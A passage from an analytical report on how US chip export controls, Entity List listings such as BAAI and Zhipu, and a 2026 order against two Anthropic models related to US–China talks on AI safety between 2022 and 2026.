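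The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the score of the H20 and three times that of the A100, which Washington blocked in 2022. By that measure, the controls were looser in early 2026 than when they began. But American companies could buy much faster chips than the H200 by then, so China did not necessarily catch up.

### The curbs of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS addressed remote access, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries over the internet. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers must now identify their end users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face new licensing requirements, because the US government thinks those countries are more likely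 than most to pass chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licenses.

The rule left the H200 concession in place. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license and that Chinese companies had ordered few, AsiaOne reported.

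### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government applied export controls to AI models themselves, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone.

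Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after a review of the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

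This was a dispute between the US government and an American company, so it is weak evidence about policy toward China. It matters for safety research because the order did not distinguish between rivals and allies. Under it, a British government tester and a Chinese engineer would both have lost access to the two models.

### What the law lets researchers share

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, but American law exempts most public research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software that the public can get and share without restriction, for example from a library or at an open conference. There are a few exceptions, such as some encryption software. An American company can therefore post an alignment method online without a license, even if it expects Chinese developers to use it. The Center for American Progress's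 plan for publishing alignment research would need no change in export law.

A second exemption covers fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. If an American and a Chinese university study how to detect deception in an open-weight model and intend to publish everything, their results are exempt, even if they delay publication briefly to protect a patent. Any results they decide to keep secret can come under the controls.

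The exemption covers what a project produces but not everything that goes into it. If an American laboratory gives its Chinese partner unpublished code to start a project, that code may still be controlled.

Even then, the laboratory may not need a license, depending on what the code does and who receives it. Most alignment software probably has no entry of its own on the Commerce Control List, so the laboratory could usually send it without one to a Chinese developer that is not on the Entity List. The laboratory's wish to protect its secrets is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the law.

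US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export." A conversation or a look at the equipment can count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains that the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. A Chinese doctoral student in California can work on publishable safety research without a license, but a Chinese engineer on a work visa may need one to see the design of an advanced chip.

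### Blacklisting a partner in safety talks

The Entity List matters more for joint work with particular institutes. In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), whose conference Sam Altman had addressed two years earlier. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says that BAAI had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes, and had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernization. Americans now need a license to send BAAI anything the export rules cover, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

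BAAI was also one of China's main hosts of AI safety discussions. It was closely involved in the IDAIS meetings, and its conferences had brought in foreign safety researchers such as Stuart Russell, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists it as a member of China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes.

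When the Beijing AI academy condemned its inclusion on the US Entity List, it cited its part in international safety dialogues (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It called the decision a "mistake" that had seriously damaged open cooperation in AI (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*). *Freezing China out of setting the rules for AI* (The Wire China, 2025) also predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks.

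The legal effect is narrower than those reactions suggest. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Entity List's licensing requirements cannot apply to a collaboration limited to fundamental research, so an American professor may still write a public paper with BAAI's staff. But sending BAAI an unpublished test for dangerous abilities would probably require a license, even if the same test could go to an unlisted Chinese laboratory without one. University lawyers may prefer to avoid a listed partner entirely, and the National Science Foundation's new funding rules give them another reason to do so.

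The US government added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization through AI research, according to a copy of the notice on frtracker.app. The list restricts what Americans send to Z.ai, not what they download from it, so it didn't stop Americans from using a Z.ai model during the July 2026 incident. They might have needed a license to send Z.ai an unpublished fix for a flaw in that model.

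The list isn't a reliable guide to which Chinese developers pose the greatest danger. By June 2026, a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). So for the time being, BAAI faced stricter limits than DeepSeek, whose models CAISI had found easy to hijack.

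### Controls and positions side by side

| Date | Change in controls | Direction | Positions on cooperation at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips for China | Tighter | No official US–China talks on AI yet |
| October 2023 | Limits cover more chips and countries | Tighter | China attends Bletchley; Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| December 2024 | Limits on memory and chipmaking tools; 140 new listings | Tighter | The leaders have just agreed on human control of nuclear decisions |
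| January 2025 | Diffusion rule; Zhipu listed | Tighter | Biden leaves office without a second round of talks |
| March–April 2025 | BAAI listed; H20 sales stopped | Tighter | No AI safety talks |
| May–August 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped; H20 sales allowed | Looser | Trump's AI Action Plan proposes no sharing with China |
| September 2025 | Entity List extended to affiliates | Tighter | No AI safety talks |
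| November 2025 | Extension to affiliates suspended | Looser | No AI safety talks |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Looser | AI safety returns to the agenda three months later |
| June 2026 | Anthropic order imposed and lifted; DeepSeek listing delayed | Mixed | Trump and Xi have agreed in May to start AI talks |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access | Tighter | Bessent expects to compare testing practices; the leaders meet in Shenzhen |

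### Did controls replace cooperation?

Talks seem to have gone ahead more when Washington tightened export controls than when it loosened them, the opposite of what would be expected if it had been replacing cooperation with controls. The October 2023 rule took effect on November 17, two days after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold talks on AI. In May 2024, a week before the Geneva talks, the Commerce Department revoked some of the licenses that let American companies supply the Chinese technology company Huawei, but both delegations still went. The December 2024 rule came 16 days after the nuclear statement in Lima. Eleven days after that rule, the two governments renewed their science agreement, though in a narrower form.

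Looser export controls in 2025 did not lead to talks on AI safety. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, let Nvidia sell the H20 to China and then opened the way for H200 sales. Over the same period, it neither resumed the Geneva talks nor offered to share safety research.

There are too few cases to conclude that tighter controls encourage talks, but the pattern is strong evidence that they don't rule talks out. American officials had already refused technical collaboration before Geneva, so their position on it had little room to harden. Bessent's offer in November 2026 was a softer position, even though the administration was about to restrict remote access.

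The idea of replacement fits individual institutes better than it fits governments. BAAI lost access to unpublished American technology that it might have used in joint safety work, and the later agreements did not restore that access.

### Were chips and safety separate subjects?

The events of November 2026 are the best evidence that Washington can handle AI talks with China and export controls separately. Bessent's Treasury Department leads the talks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule and directing its release. The officials in charge of talking to Beijing evidently did not think the rule would wreck the talks.

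The timing also had domestic causes. The Commerce Department had long been working on the rule and could use it to answer its critics, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The House had already passed a bill aimed at the same loophole. Four days before the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

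Beijing protested on November 17. The next day, Xi Jinping called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). He met Trump on November 19.

But the separation is incomplete. Washington delayed the DeepSeek listing to protect its relations with Beijing. It also suspended the extension to affiliates as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own new controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. American officials were therefore willing to bargain over export controls. They got minerals and calmer trade relations in return, and neither exchange involved a Chinese commitment on AI safety.

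### Did the dispute over chips block the talks?

Chinese officials connect U.S. restrictions to the AI dialogue. On October 20, 2026, China's commerce ministry protested after Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. In one sentence, it asked the United States to revoke its restrictions and to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry did not threaten to leave the dialogue, and it seems to have seen the talks as another way to seek relief from the restrictions.

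China's reaction to the November rule was similar. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Washington was interfering in China's scientific and technological cooperation with other countries. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the curbs departed from the leaders' consensus, and it both threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation. Neither ministry made the AI talks conditional on removing the curbs.

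The dispute over chip exports probably helped keep a second round of AI talks from being scheduled, but it doesn't seem to have been enough to end the talks by itself. Beijing agreed in principle to that round in August 2024, despite two years of American chip controls. It had shown a month earlier that it would break off security talks over a dispute, when it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

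Chip access may also have lost some of its value as a bargaining tool. Bessent attributed the small number of H200 orders to Chinese efforts to build a domestic supply. If he is right, an American offer to loosen the rules further would secure fewer safety commitments than it might have in 2024. New restrictions could still do damage. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the November curbs were among several things that could test the détente.

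The evidence best supports a mix of the second and third readings. Washington mostly decides on chips and safety talks separately, but Beijing uses each meeting to complain about chips, and each government adjusts its restrictions when it wants something else from the other.

### What else changed in 2025 and 2026

The events of January 2025 make it hard to tell whether export controls hardened positions. Within 18 days, BIS issued the diffusion rule and added Zhipu to the Entity List, Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on joint AI research with China, and RAND published its warning about technical cooperation. Any of the first four events could have influenced what followed.

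The administration's lack of interest in safety talks lasted through months of looser chip rules, so the change of president explains it better than the controls do. DeepSeek's success explains more of the reaction in Congress, since Hawley was responding to it directly. The controls may have contributed to that reaction indirectly. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that they pushed Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently, and DeepSeek's efficiency was part of what alarmed American politicians.

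Talks resumed in 2026 under the same president, so a change of government can't explain their return. Anthropic's Mythos model and the fear of misuse by terrorists and criminals explain it better than the H200 rule, though the rule may have improved the mood. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came too late to explain why the talks started, but they could well have helped persuade both governments to add an incident channel in September.

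### People who changed their advice

Several people changed their advice during these years, but their stated reasons mostly had little to do with export controls. The IDAIS scientists narrowed their requests as they grew more worried about cyberattacks and biological misuse. Dario Amodei came to support coordination with China because of the July incidents and the speed of automated AI research, and he defended chip controls throughout.

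Matt Sheehan of Carnegie went from suggesting a symbolic first step in 2024 to favoring technical exchanges on testing in 2026, though he wanted to keep chips out of the talks.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also came to want more technical contact, and she is the clearest in treating new restrictions as a threat to it. She had asked both governments not to announce new restrictions just before a meeting. Washington announced some just before the leaders were due to meet in November, but the meeting still took place.
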